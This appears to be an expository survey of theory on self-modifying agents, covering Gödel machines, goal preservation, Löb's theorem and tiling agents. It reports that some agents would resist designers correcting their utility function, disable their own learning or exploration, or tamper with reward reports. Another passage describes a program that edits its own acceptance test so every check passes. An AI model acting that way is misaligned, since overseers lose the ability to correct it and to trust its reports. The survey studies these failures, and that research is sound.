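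The questioner suggested that a program could end up with any code by overwriting itself with a random string, or by waiting until it met a different agent and copying that agent's code. The sceptic compared using the random string to setting oneself on fire. He or she later dropped the appeal to Gödel and argued instead that a program could in principle obtain any text this way, but that most texts are extremely unlikely. This is true, since a program that overwrites itself with 1,000 random symbols has about a 1 in 10^2107 chance of getting a particular text.

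The sceptic also expected that a mathematician could work out how few successors a lasting program can realistically have, but offered no proof. Part of the claim follows from arithmetic. If a program has a 90 per cent chance of still being executable after it modifies itself, then executable texts must account for 90 per cent of the probability across its possible successors, however rare such texts are among all strings. This is how a program must choose if it is to last, but it does not prevent any program from writing a particular string.

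No program can decide, for every string it might write, what that string will do when run. Even the sceptic's modest standard, that the program remain executable, is undecidable, because a text that runs some program q and then crashes reaches a failure state exactly when q halts. A program can still switch to such a text without knowing the outcome, so the sceptic's objection applies only to a program that must first establish that its successor belongs to the cluster.

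### Editing the test of sameness

Some programs could also change the test that determines whether a successor counts as the same program. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that such a system loses any unconditional standard of sameness. The argument starts from the premise that a change modifies something only if part of that thing stays the same. For example, von Neumann's automaton does not rewrite its description while building from it. Perrier calls the preserved part a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and considers systems that can modify it too.

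Perrier represents a system's states as vectors and describes the system with three operators. The update operator U changes the state, the difference operator D labels the system's parts, and the self-representation operator R builds a description of the system from those labels. A fourth operator, the projector Π, picks out the portion of the state that makes the system count as the same. An update preserves this portion if UΠ = ΠU, meaning that picking out the portion before the update gives the same result as picking it out afterward.

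Perrier calls self-modification weak when some Π, other than the trivial choices that pick out everything or nothing, is compatible in this way with U, D and R. In strong self-modification, the update disturbs every labelled part. Perrier proves that such an update generally also disturbs the system's self-description, unless the effects happen to cancel, and concludes that the system has an identity only relative to whichever standard someone chooses to hold fixed. According to Perrier, superintelligence as usually defined would be strongly self-modifying, because it could change every part of itself. Existing systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, come close but still keep some standard fixed.

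The conclusion does not follow from the formal definition of strong self-modification. A counterexample is a system with four parts whose update swaps part 1 with part 2 and part 3 with part 4. The update disturbs every part, so the system meets the definition, but parts 1 and 2 always remain a pair. If Π picks out this pair, then UΠ = ΠU, and Π is also compatible with D. If the self-description consists only of the labels (R = D), then Π meets all of Perrier's conditions for unconditional identity, and the system is both strongly and weakly self-modifying. In an informal passage, Perrier describes strong self-modification as the case where no such Π survives. On that description, the loss of a fixed standard is true by definition.

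As with Zhang and colleagues' claim about safety rules, a system that can edit a part will not necessarily edit it. A rotating program that is allowed to overwrite its reference text, but contains no instruction that does so, keeps the same standard for as long as it runs.

Perrier is right about a program that does edit its test, because its later checks then apply the new standard. If the rotating program raises the number of replacements it allows from one to 1,000, any text as long as its 1,000-symbol payload will pass, whatever that text does. The program's own records would show only successful checks, even if nothing of the original payload was left. An outsider who had kept the original text could still compare it with the current one and count the differences. Perrier observes that source control and deployment records already make this comparison possible for ordinary software.

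## Changing code only when current goals approve

A program can judge each change to its code by the results, rather than by whether the successor is still the same program. It keeps a piece of code unless replacing it would serve its present goals better. Under this rule it can replace any of its code, including the kernel, the acceptance test and even the goals. But it has to predict what a successor will achieve, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can do this for every program. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) handled this by letting a program change itself only after it has found a proof that the change is useful.

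### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine is an ordinary computer with a lifetime of T steps. Its initial software contains a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and may do so badly, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The designer also supplies a utility function u, a formula that scores the machine's future performance. In Schmidhuber's main example, u is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. A designer could instead use, for example, the total reward in the worst case.

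The proof searcher works from axioms that the designer has written into the software. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of storage from one step to the next;
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both read 1;
- the environment, where the axioms may be as weak as the assumption that inputs follow some unknown computable probability distribution;
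- the initial contents of storage, including the text of the software;
- the utility function;
- standard mathematics, such as arithmetic and probability theory.

The software therefore contains a complete description of itself, as a quine does.

The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can alter the current proof only through six fixed instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. A third turns the observed contents of storage into a line of the proof, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to establish its output. No technique can add an invalid step, so the machine does not have to check finished proofs separately.

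The searcher gives short techniques more time than long ones. A technique twenty bits long gets about a millionth of the total, so the searcher may take weeks to reach a proof that the technique would produce in a second if run alone. This slowdown factor does not depend on the difficulty of the problem. Schmidhuber accepts the slowdown in the initial searcher because the machine can later replace the searcher with a faster one.

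### The target theorem

The searcher looks for a proof about a particular candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog. This program does the rewriting, so its result is the successor. The statement to prove, the target theorem, has this form:

```
u(run switchprog at time t1)  >  u(do not run it at time t1)
```

If the machine does not run switchprog at t1, it keeps running its current software, including the search for other candidates. The time t1 is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. A change happens in four steps.

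1. A proof technique writes a candidate switchprog into storage and extends the proof line by line.
2. An instruction named `check` tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem for that candidate.
3. If it is, and t1 has not yet come too close, `check` sets a single bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1. No other instruction can set this bit.
4. When the clock has passed t1, `check` hands control to switchprog, which may rewrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms, the utility function and `check` itself.

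The machine cannot rewrite the parts of storage that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. New software also cannot change how the processor carries out an instruction, or which rewards the environment gives for which actions. The machine can still act on the physical world. Schmidhuber imagines one with a 100-year lifetime that proves it will gain by spending ten years building faster hardware.

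Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber suggests a machine whose first problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a very general learning algorithm by Marcus Hutter that goes through an enormous set-up phase before it acts. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left, the environment gives a reward of 1 for each step spent pressing a lever and never gives more, and any rewrite takes at least ten steps, during which the machine gets no reward. A ten-step rewrite that makes the machine start pressing the lever brings a total reward of 990. If the machine waits, it loses at least one more step, so it can get at most 989. The proof needs only this upper limit, not a prediction of which candidates the searcher would have found later.

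The machine in this example may well delete its proof searcher too, since it has nothing left to gain from searching. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine may make itself "dumb" in such an environment. So unlike the rule of keeping the kernel, this rule does not preserve a program's ability to modify itself.

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem that uses ≥ instead of >. Under the strict version, the machine keeps its current code in a tie, so useless but harmless code can survive indefinitely. The relaxed version lets the machine replace its code with anything that is provably no worse, so it can add or remove such code.

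### What global optimality covers

Schmidhuber proves what he calls a global optimality theorem. It assumes that the utility function can be written as a formula and that the axioms do not contradict one another. Under these assumptions, if the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, running it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

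The proof is short because the target theorem already includes the comparison between switching now and waiting. Its right-hand side, the value of not switching now, includes the value of every better candidate that the present searcher would find later. Suppose rewrite A would bring 60, but the searcher would find rewrite B tomorrow, and waiting for B would bring 80. The target theorem for A is then false, since 60 is less than 80, so a machine that proves only true statements can't prove it and will wait.

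The same reasoning covers changes to the proof searcher. The left-hand side of the target theorem is the value of the machine's whole remaining life after the switch, including any later changes that its new searcher makes. Any harmful change the new searcher would make therefore already lowers this value. The machine doesn't need a second test for changes to its test, or a third for changes to the second. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels into one. However, the Löbian obstacle may prevent the machine from finding such proofs about a successor that relies on the same proof system.

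The theorem requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent, so they must describe the hardware and the environment correctly. An axiom could wrongly state that a lever gives a reward of 1 per step when it gives none. Even if this contradicts no other axiom, the machine could use it to prove that it should give up a good problem solver and press the lever. Schmidhuber concedes that real hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic machine would work with statements that hold only with some probability.

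"Global" optimality is also narrower than it sounds, because the comparison covers only what the present searcher would reach in the time left, not every program that exists. Suppose rewrite A would bring 60 and rewrite B would bring 100 if the machine ran it now, but the searcher would take so long to find B that waiting would bring only 50. The machine may then switch to A, and this is globally optimal in the theorem's sense. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a target theorem. A machine that starts with a poor problem solver and never proves anything about it keeps that solver permanently.

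Zhang and colleagues claim that their self-modifying programs, given a suitable modifier and evaluator, are equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherit its global optimality. For that to hold, the evaluator would have to require a proof about the successor's whole future. An evaluator that only scores a time-limited simulation cannot guarantee global optimality, because a successor may fail after the simulation ends.

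### Improvements that no proof reaches

An acceptance test that demands proofs is sound if the proof system proves only true statements, but it will also reject some real improvements. Moser and colleagues show this with a score J(p), which is 1 if program p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Program q improves on p if J(q) = 1 and J(p) = 0.

No program can list all the pairs (p, q) in which q improves on p. To see why, suppose that some program L did list them.

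1. Let g be a program that outputs 1 on every input, so that J(g) = 1.
2. From the pairs that L lists, keep those in which the second program is g. Their first programs are exactly the programs that score 0.
3. A second procedure can list all the programs that score 1, just as one can list the programs that halt on input 0.
4. Every program appears on exactly one of these two lists. To find the score of any program, run both procedures until it turns up.

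This method would decide for every program whether it outputs 1 on input 0, which Rice's theorem rules out. So L does not exist.

By contrast, a program can list all provable improvements. Proofs are finite texts that a program can check, so it can go through all texts from the shortest upwards and list each pair (p, q) for which it finds a proof that q improves on p. If the proof system is sound, this list contains only real improvements. But it must miss infinitely many of them. If it missed only a finite number, a programmer could add those pairs by hand and get a program that lists every real improvement, which is impossible.

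The difficulty is in checking the old program, p. Anyone can verify that the new program, q, outputs 1 by running it until it does. But if p runs forever, running it can't show that it will never output 1.

A small change to the program in Fenner's version of Gödel's theorem gives an explicit example. The program p searches for a proof that p itself does not output 1 on input 0, and outputs 1 if it finds one. If p found such a proof, the system could also prove, by tracing the finite run, that p outputs 1, so the system would be inconsistent. In a consistent system, therefore, p searches forever and scores 0. Infinitely many programs output 1 on input 0, including the simple program g, and all of them improve on p. But a proof that any of them improves on p would also prove that p does not output 1, and the system has no such proof. A program that accepts only provable improvements will therefore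 never replace p.

Schmidhuber argues that these limits should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much either if there is no proof that a change is useful. The example of p counts against this, because a person who believes the proof system is consistent can follow the argument above, conclude that p will never output 1, and replace it. The designer could give the machine the same ability by adding the system's consistency as an axiom, but the construction would then produce a new p for the enlarged system.

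His reply to Rice's theorem is better. He writes that the theorem concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs and unlimited time, whereas a real Gödel machine will meet a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. For a lifetime of T steps, the relevant score is whether a program outputs 1 within T steps. A procedure can compute this for every program, so the argument about lists no longer applies. However, a machine that tests a successor by running it for T steps spends its whole lifetime on the test. To benefit, it has to find proofs in much less time than the runs they predict would take, and it must ignore every improvement it can't prove in time.

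For Moser and colleagues' score, any acceptance test that always finishes and never wrongly approves a change must miss some improvements. According to Zhang and colleagues, builders of practical systems have replaced proofs with statistical tests, even in systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Three ways to value the future

A Gödel machine may rewrite its own utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that a machine might adopt a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards. The machine evaluates the switch by the rewards it would really receive under its current function, so the promised rewards don't count in the new function's favor. Everitt and colleagues examined when this reasoning holds, leaving aside proofs and computing time and assuming an agent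 that calculates expected utility perfectly.

At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In a variant of the model, it chooses its next policy, the rule that selects an action in every possible situation, instead of its next utility function. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A perfect score at every step therefore adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the maximum total is 10 if γ is 0.9.

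Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value a possible future.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts that its current policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it changes in itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts the actions that its changed self would take.

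Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's play earns an average of 0.6 per step as long as its goal is to win. Under the new function all moves are equally good, so its play would earn only 0.1 per step as measured by the old function. The agent makes a good move in the current step either way, and it can either keep its utility function or replace it for the steps that follow.

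| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | keeps |

All three agents value keeping the goal at 0.6 × 10 = 6. The hedonistic agent scores switching with the new function, which gives 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent overlooks the effect of switching on its later moves, so it also values switching at 6. The realistic agent values switching at 0.6 for the current step plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 for all later steps, for a total of 1.5.

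Everitt and colleagues prove that these results are general. No policy has a higher hedonistic value than the one that always sets the utility function to 1. After such a change, an agent might do nothing but protect itself to keep its perfect score, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to every change in itself, so it may pick a ruinous one by accident.

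In the chess example, the ignorant agent would be safe if it changed itself only for a strict gain, because it would then keep its code in a tie. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard uses this requirement to prove that an agent will not change its utility function or discount factor, and defends it by asking why an agent would make the effort for no improvement. But the requirement gives less protection when one act affects both the world and the agent. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. If the route over the rock is slightly shorter, an ignorant rover sees a strict gain in taking it.

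### What a realistic agent preserves

The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues concerns the realistic agent and does not need the strict rule. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, then in every situation the agent actually reaches, its current policy chooses an action as good as the one the first policy would have chosen, judged by the first utility function.

The proof shows that if the policy in force at one step is optimal by the first utility function, the next policy also acts optimally. The current policy could hand over to the original policy, which would act optimally after any observation. Handing over instead to a policy that acts worse after even one possible observation would lower the expected value, because the agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore does not make that choice. The same argument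 applies to each later step.

The theorem assumes that the agent foresees the effects of its changes and never makes a mistake in choosing. It also assumes that changes inside the agent affect its utility and observations only through the actions that follow. This second assumption fails if others can read the agent's code. Suppose the chess agent's opponent reads it and resigns every game once the goal is "always 1". Each later step then scores 1 under the old goal, so switching is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 and keeping is worth 6. A realistic agent gives up its old goal because switching scores higher under that goal.

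Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent preserves how well its actions serve the goal, but not necessarily the text of the goal. Everitt and colleagues note that for any policy there is a utility function that equals 1 whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. The chess agent could therefore replace "win at chess" with "make the move that my original policy would make" and play just as well. The theorem also covers only situations the agent can reach, so a later policy may contain terrible responses to positions that will never occur in its games. A realistic agent is free to make both changes, although an acceptance test that compares code character by character would reject them.

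The realistic agent keeps its goal even if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that it will resist designers who try to correct its utility function, because the correction is a loss when measured by its current function. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learns more about what they want, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove code that makes it explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. Their theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations. An agent whose goal is the reward that the chess program reports could alter that program to report wins, without changing its own utility function. A Gödel machine whose utility is the sum of its reward inputs could tamper with those inputs in the same way.

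### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents do not choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what remains of the theorem if an agent's choices are only nearly optimal. Their agent is an ε-optimiser, meaning that the total discounted utility it can expect is at most ε below the best possible. They found that after t − 1 steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

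```
min( ε / γ^(t−1),  1/(1−γ) )
```

The first term grows exponentially with t because the agent discounts future losses, and the second is the most the agent can lose. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so the agent can accept it as long as this discounted loss does not exceed ε.

Tětek and colleagues give an example with two actions, 1 and 0, which give rewards of 1 and 0. Each policy in a sequence selects the next one as its successor. The early policies take action 1, and from some point on all of them take action 0. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a margin of error ε = 0.1, the agent can take action 1 for 44 steps and then action 0 forever. Measured from the first step, it loses 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097 out of a possible 10, which is within the margin. Measured from step 45, it loses all the reward that was still available.

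An average can also obscure a large loss that follows a rare event. With the same numbers, suppose some first observation has a 1 per cent chance of occurring. A successor that fails completely only after that observation loses 9 if it occurs, but 0.09 on average. The agent may choose this successor, however good its judgement is in the other 99 per cent of cases.

The example with two actions does not show that self-modification causes the decline. A program that never changes its code could count its steps, take action 1 for the first 44 and action 0 afterwards, and lose just as much. Tětek and colleagues avoid this case by describing an ε-optimiser as one that stays within ε of the best in every situation it could get into. A fixed program can meet this condition by applying the same nearly reliable decision procedure afresh at each step. A self-modifying agent may replace that procedure,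 and their theorem requires the agent to be nearly optimal only at the start. The danger they identify is that a guarantee about a decision procedure no longer applies once the agent has replaced that procedure.

Mistaken knowledge does less damage over time than mistaken choices. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of 10, measured at any step. The loss does not grow over time, because the agent chooses perfectly by its own nearly correct standard and so has no reason to become worse by that standard.

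They also claim that the theorem of Everitt and colleagues holds only "almost surely", meaning that it could fail in events with probability zero. But both papers require beliefs that give every observation a positive probability, so no finite sequence of observations has probability zero, and the two versions of the theorem agree.

All these bounds describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline this fast, and their model leaves out people who might step in and correct it. They also point out that the decline is harmless to anyone who cares as little about the future as the discount factor implies. It matters when designers use discounting only to make the calculation manageable. They suggest studying agents that have a finite life and do not discount. Their argument implies that such an agent, if it starts within ε of the best, can never have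 an expected future loss greater than ε, because later losses count in full. The utility function in Schmidhuber's main example also adds up all rewards until the end of the machine's life without discounting them.

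## Trusting a successor that reasons with the same proofs

A program that requires proof before changing its code has to prove things about the code it keeps as well as the code it replaces. Suppose program p runs a warehouse robot and is considering swapping its slow sorting routine for a faster one. Everything else, including the part that searches for proofs and acts on them, goes into the successor q unchanged. Proving that the new routine sorts correctly is easy. But q will act on proofs that p has never checked, in situations that p has never encountered. The only basis p has for trusting these actions is that q will have proved each of them good in the same proof system that p uses.

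Most people would accept that as sufficient. The program can't, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the sentence "T has a proof of φ". T can express this sentence because proofs, like programs, can be encoded as numbers. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

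The sentence □φ → φ means "if T has a proof of φ, then φ is true". T can prove this sentence only when T can also prove φ itself. For example, if T cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then T also cannot prove "if T has a proof of the conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

The argument needs three facts about T.

- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can check the proof line by line.
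- **Distribution:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining two proofs gives a third.
- **Repetition:** T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution.
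4. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by distribution again.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by repetition.
6. T proves □L → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. With step 6, T proves □L → φ.
8. T proves L, because L is equivalent to □L → φ.
9. T proves □L, by necessitation.
10. T proves φ, from steps 7 and 9.

If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent". A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

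The three facts also hold in many logics that have nothing to do with arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the argument to standard logics of knowledge and belief, where □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". S4 and S5 include the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, which says that whatever the agent knows is true. Once the agent can form sentences like L, that axiom yields a proof of everything. The belief logic KD45 assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but even this is enough to make the logic inconsistent once such sentences are allowed. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

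### Agents that act only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modification in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky announced in the LessWrong post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent is one whose decision rule approves building very similar agents, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

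In the simplest version, an agent has a goal G. Let Good(b) be the sentence "if the agent takes action b, then either nothing important changes or G is achieved". The agent takes action b only after proving Good(b) in T. Building a successor is one of its possible actions.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also impose what they call the Vingean principle, that p must be able to approve q without predicting exactly what q will do. If p could work out q's every move in advance, q would hardly be cleverer than p. So p has to reason about all of q's possible actions together, and the obvious argument goes like this.

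1. T proves that if q takes action b, then □Good(b). To show this, p reads q's text and confirms that q moves the robot's motors only after checking a proof.
2. To approve q, p needs T to prove that if q takes action b, then Good(b).
3. Line 2 would follow from line 1 if T also proved □Good(b) → Good(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □Good(b) → Good(b), then T proves Good(b).
5. Since p doesn't know which actions q will choose, line 3 has to hold for every b. T would then prove every action good, including driving the robot into a wall.

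The Löbian obstacle is that the argument for q fails without line 3, even if q's reasoning code is identical to p's, but with line 3, p would approve anything. A designer could instead add a rule that accepts exact copies of the reasoning code without proof. A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher can meet the same obstacle.

Yudkowsky argues for using proofs because small risks accumulate over many changes. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the program, a million changes have about a 63 per cent chance of ruining it. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk per change, because everything that follows from true axioms is true. He expects early self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to apply, and considers statistical tests unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic.

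### A weaker theory for each successor

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is right without contradicting Löb's theorem. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ" for every φ. When φ contains a variable n, the axiom covers every number n at once. T2 is T1 plus the same axioms about T1. If the theorems of T0 are true, so are those of T1 and T2.

An agent that uses T2 can now complete the argument for a successor that uses T1. Line 1 gives "T1 proves Good(b)", and an axiom of T2 lets the agent infer Good(b) from this.

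| Agent | Its theory | Theory of the successors it can approve | Handovers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| p2 | T2 | T1 or T0 | 2 |
| p1 | T1 | T0 | 1 |
| p0 | T0 | only theories weaker than T0 | 0 at this level or above |

After two handovers, p0 can't approve another agent that reasons as well as it does. It can still take ordinary actions and build machines simple enough for it to predict. Starting with T1000 gives a thousand handovers instead of two. An agent could also use a theory that contains all of T0, T1, T2 and so on, and approve a successor at any of these levels. But it has to pick one, and if it picks level one million, only a million handovers remain. Higher infinite levels also run out, because every descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that label such levels, comes to an end.

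Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than its predecessor. Goodstein sequences, for example, are sequences of whole numbers that typically climb to enormous values before they fall to 0. T0 can prove for each starting number that the sequence reaches 0, but it can't prove this for all starting numbers in a single theorem. T1 can, because its axioms allow the step from "T0 proves each case" to "each case is true". If p1 relied on this theorem to show that some routine always finishes, its successor p0 could not show that the routine does.

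### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains a chain of theories, U0, U1, U2 and so on, that never weakens. Each theory contains arithmetic and trusts the next one, meaning that it has the axioms "if the next theory proves φ, then φ".

In this simple form the chain is inconsistent. Raising every index by 1 turns a proof in U0 into a proof in U1, and U0 can prove this. U0 can also prove that whatever U1 proves is true. It can therefore prove that whatever U0 proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement, including false ones.

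The draft repairs this by making the axioms of theory number n apply only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each theory can prove by direct calculation that its own number meets this condition, so it still trusts the next one. But it can't prove that every number does, since that would amount to proving set theory consistent, which arithmetic is too weak to do. The step that raised all the indices therefore fails. However, U0 proves that some number violates the condition, so an agent using U0 would believe that set theory is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician rejects.

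The false belief also leads to bad actions. Suppose an agent must press a button once, at any time it likes. At step n the agent uses Un, and it presses the button unless Un proves that a later version of itself will press it. At every step, Un supports the following argument.

1. The next version will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If the next version leaves it alone, then the next theory in the chain has proved that some later version will press it.
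3. Whatever the next theory proves is true, so some later version will press it.
4. In both cases the button gets pressed after step n, so there is no need to press it now.

Every version reasons this way, so no version ever presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox. Each theory proves the false statement that a later version will press the button, but stays consistent because it never specifies the step at which this will happen. The argument uses only each theory's trust in the next, so a different condition on the axioms wouldn't prevent the paradox, but a deadline would. If the agent has to press the button by step 100, the version at step 100 can't leave it to a later one.

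So a proof-based agent with too little trust in its successors can't approve any of them, and one with too much can leave all the work to them.

### Trust for an unknown number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, another method in the draft, avoids both failures. Its theory Tκ contains arithmetic and a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the theory doesn't specify. For every statement φ(κ) it also has this axiom:

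```
if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)
```

The agent p takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action is safe for κ steps. Under this rule, p can approve a successor q that uses the same theory and the same rule.

1. Whatever q does, Tκ has proved it safe for κ steps from the moment q starts.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom makes q's action safe for κ − 1 steps from that moment.
3. q starts one step after p acts. If p checks that first step directly, everything is safe for κ steps from the moment p acts.
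4. If κ is 0, "safe for κ steps" is trivially true.
5. So Tκ proves that building q is safe for κ steps, which is what p's rule requires.

Each handover uses up one step of trust, but one step of time has also passed, so q can approve its own successor in the same way without trust running out. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because for a sentence φ that doesn't mention κ, Tκ proves only "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ", and it can't prove that κ > 0.

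The theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so all the theorems of Tκ are true with κ = 0. Suppose they are all true with κ = n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms hold if φ(n) is true whenever Tκ proves φ(κ), which is what we have supposed. So the theorems are true for every value of κ. An outsider can therefore conclude that the whole line of agents is safe for any number of steps, although the agents can't.

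In *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant objects that the chain is finite because agent number n would eventually discover that κ isn't greater than n and stop. The reply is that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build the next one. This is correct because every value of κ is compatible with the axioms.

The method also makes the agent press the button instead of postponing. If the goal is "pressed now or within κ further steps", pressing the button now achieves the goal for every κ. Postponing fails if κ is 0, so the agent can't prove that postponing works.

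The drawback is that κ has no clear meaning. A designer can explain why the axioms are safe, but it's hard to see what it would mean for an agent to believe that its own proofs are reliable for κ steps when κ might be 0. The agent also looks only for some action that provably reaches the goal and doesn't compare actions to find the best. Yudkowsky considers such a rule too weak, but he also considers full maximisation impossible for an agent with limited computing power. He thinks Schmidhuber's switching rule for the Gödel machine, which lies between the two, is underspecified.

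### Replacing proof with probability

Real agents mostly reason with probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But probabilities make it harder to use suggestions from an untrusted program safely. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so an agent can safely let such a program suggest actions as long as it checks the accompanying proofs. A probability can fall when new evidence arrives, so the program could mislead the agent by presenting only the evidence in favour of an action, and the agent would have no conclusive proof to check.

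In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a rule, probabilistic reflection, for an agent that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P. If a < P(φ) < b, the agent assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". For example, if P(φ) is 0.8, the agent is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.79 and 0.81.

The diagonal lemma still produces awkward sentences, such as a sentence G that means "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were 0.8, the agent would be certain that P(G) is below 0.9, and therefore certain that it is below 1. That is what G means, so P(G) would have to be 1, not 0.8. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) = 1. The agent is then certain that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, and also certain that P(G) is less than 1. No contradiction follows, because the rule never makes the agent certain that P(G) is exactly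 1.

The agent gives up exact knowledge of its own probabilities and, in the case of G, is certain of something slightly false. No computer could carry out the scheme in full, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft gave no method for turning it into a working agent.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and revising them day by day. Its defining property is that, if these probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This implies a form of self-trust. A logical inductor's present probability for φ, conditional on its assigning φ a probability above 90 per cent on some later day, is at least about 90 per cent. This respects the Vingean principle, because the inductor doesn't have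 to work out today what its later calculation will find.

This self-trust holds only in the limit, with no set day by which the inductor becomes reliable. *Understanding Trust* (Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, 2025) notes that its early beliefs can be almost anything. An inductor that trusts its future beliefs also need not trust its future actions. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier worked on adding a decision rule to logical induction, but they did not obtain a tiling theorem.

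### Tiling by expected utility

*Understanding Trust* starts from the decision rule instead. According to Demski and colleagues, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its current situation.

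Demski and colleagues' first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, with an action for every situation. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, which excludes cases like a chess opponent who resigns after reading the agent's code. Any plan that involves self-modification then produces the same behaviour as some plan without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. They admit that this result isn't very satisfying. The agent makes every choice in one calculation, so there is no later version for it to trust.

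An agent that chooses one action at a time does have later versions, but they may fail to coordinate. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there's an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 when it could have had $10. This gives it good reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases. The second theorem does so by assuming, in effect, that the agent already regards its own decisions as good.

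In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. Each self-modification may fix only one later choice and may not force further modifications.

1. Making the modification is worth the same as behaving identically now without it, in the case where the later version chooses c anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the case where the later version makes the best possible choice.
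3. The agent assumes that it loses nothing if the later version finds this choice by its own calculation.
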